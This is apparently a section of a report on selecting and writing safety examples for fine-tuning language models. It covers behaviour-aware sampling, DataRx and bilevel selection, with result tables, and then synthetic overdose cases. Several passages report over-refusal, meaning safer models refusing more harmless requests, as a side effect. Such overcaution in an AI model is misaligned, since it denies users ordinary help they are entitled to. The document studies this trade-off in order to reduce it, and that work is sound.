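### Adding chosen safety examples

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so developers often add safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which ones to add, using an approach they call behaviour-aware sampling. They sorted a pool of 2,483 safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. When they compared 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most.

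The researchers then added different numbers of safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mix. One method took an equal number of refusals from each harm category. Another took the most typical refusals, those closest to the average of their category. The table gives harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 4. With no safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Examples added | Random | Refusals, equal numbers per category | Refusals, most typical |
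|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.09 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Choosing examples carefully helped most with about 100 to 250 of them. With 350 and 1,000 examples, typical refusals did worse than random ones, as one would expect if they left out the less typical cases. The figures for typical refusals come from single runs, so they only weakly support the worry that selection loses rare cases. Over-refusal on XSTest rose as the researchers added examples.

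Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, look for the examples that a particular model handles worst. They first compute the model's average internal activity for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score is its similarity to the refusal average minus its similarity to the harmful-answer average. For each candidate example, they have the model answer the harmful request itself, then subtract that answer's refusal score from the score of the safe answer in the dataset. The larger the difference, the worse the model currently handles the example.

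Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on seven ordinary tasks, with one safety example added for every hundred task examples. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers for two sources of safety data, BeaverTails and Aegis.

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals, equal numbers per category | 27.9% | 6.0% |
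| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Adding roughly 70 to 100 random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers, while adding the same number from Aegis greatly reduced it. The researchers suspect that BeaverTails is noisy. Adding poor safety data can therefore be worse than adding none. With DataRx, both sources helped. As in the previous study, safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

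Both methods would probably miss the case of the user who asks about a carpet after swallowing pills, because they select refusals of harmful requests and the right response here is urgent help. To keep cases like this, a developer would need to score examples on whether the answer deals with the emergency.

Bilevel selection uses trusted answers of any kind as its guide, whether or not they are refusals. Shi and colleagues give each of the $N$ candidate examples a weight $w_i$ and solve two nested problems:

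$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\left(\theta^*(w); z_j^{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

The inner problem trains a model on the weighted candidates $z_i$. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that this model predicts the $M$ clinician-reviewed answers well. Solving both exactly would take too long, so the researchers update the model and the weights together in small steps. In an earlier version of the method, 5% of the examples received 42% of the total weight. The researchers added a penalty for uneven weights, which cut that share to 13%.

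They tested the selector on 25,000 candidates, of which 5,000 had unsafe answers, and kept 80%.

| Candidates used | Llama 3.1 8B, safe rate | Qwen3 8B, safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| DSIR | 62.7% | 81.3% |
| Bilevel selection | 69.3% | 85.6% |

DSIR did no better than random choice, perhaps because safe and unsafe answers to medical questions share most of their vocabulary. Bilevel selection had the highest safe rate for both models. But random removal also raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, although it should have left the proportion of unsafe answers in the data unchanged. Each method was run with only one random seed, so part of bilevel selection's 6.4-point advantage over random choice could be due to chance. A complete run took about eight hours on one graphics card, so the main requirement is the clinicians' time. If their 25,000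 answers include no overdoses mentioned in passing, the selector is unlikely to favour such cases.

### Writing synthetic cases

When the pool contains too few examples of a kind, a developer can write more or have a language model write them. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini replace the unsafe answers to about 3,000 harmful requests with refusals, which cost about $0.70. Adding examples from this set made a model safer than adding random safe examples from the original dataset did. Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to revise 45,000 medical answers by removing the risks and keeping the useful advice.

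Both projects rewrote answers to existing prompts. If a kind of case is missing from the data, the developer also needs new prompts, and so has to know that the kind exists. A set about overdoses could vary the drug, the amount, the time since the person took it and the language of the message. It should also include harmless near matches, such as a question about carpet from somebody who has just taken a daily vitamin. Without these, the model might treat every mention of a pill as an emergency. The earlier experiment with 248 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones suggests that even a small number of such prompts can reduce over-refusal.

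Generated prompts can be repetitive, and the model that writes the answers can make the same mistake in every answer. Automatic checks catch only some of these mistakes. In the medical study, the judge model's safety ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings 88.8% of the time. A doctor can read the answers to all fifty new overdose messages. The developer should then exempt the messages and their answers from deduplication and quality filters, which might otherwise remove them.
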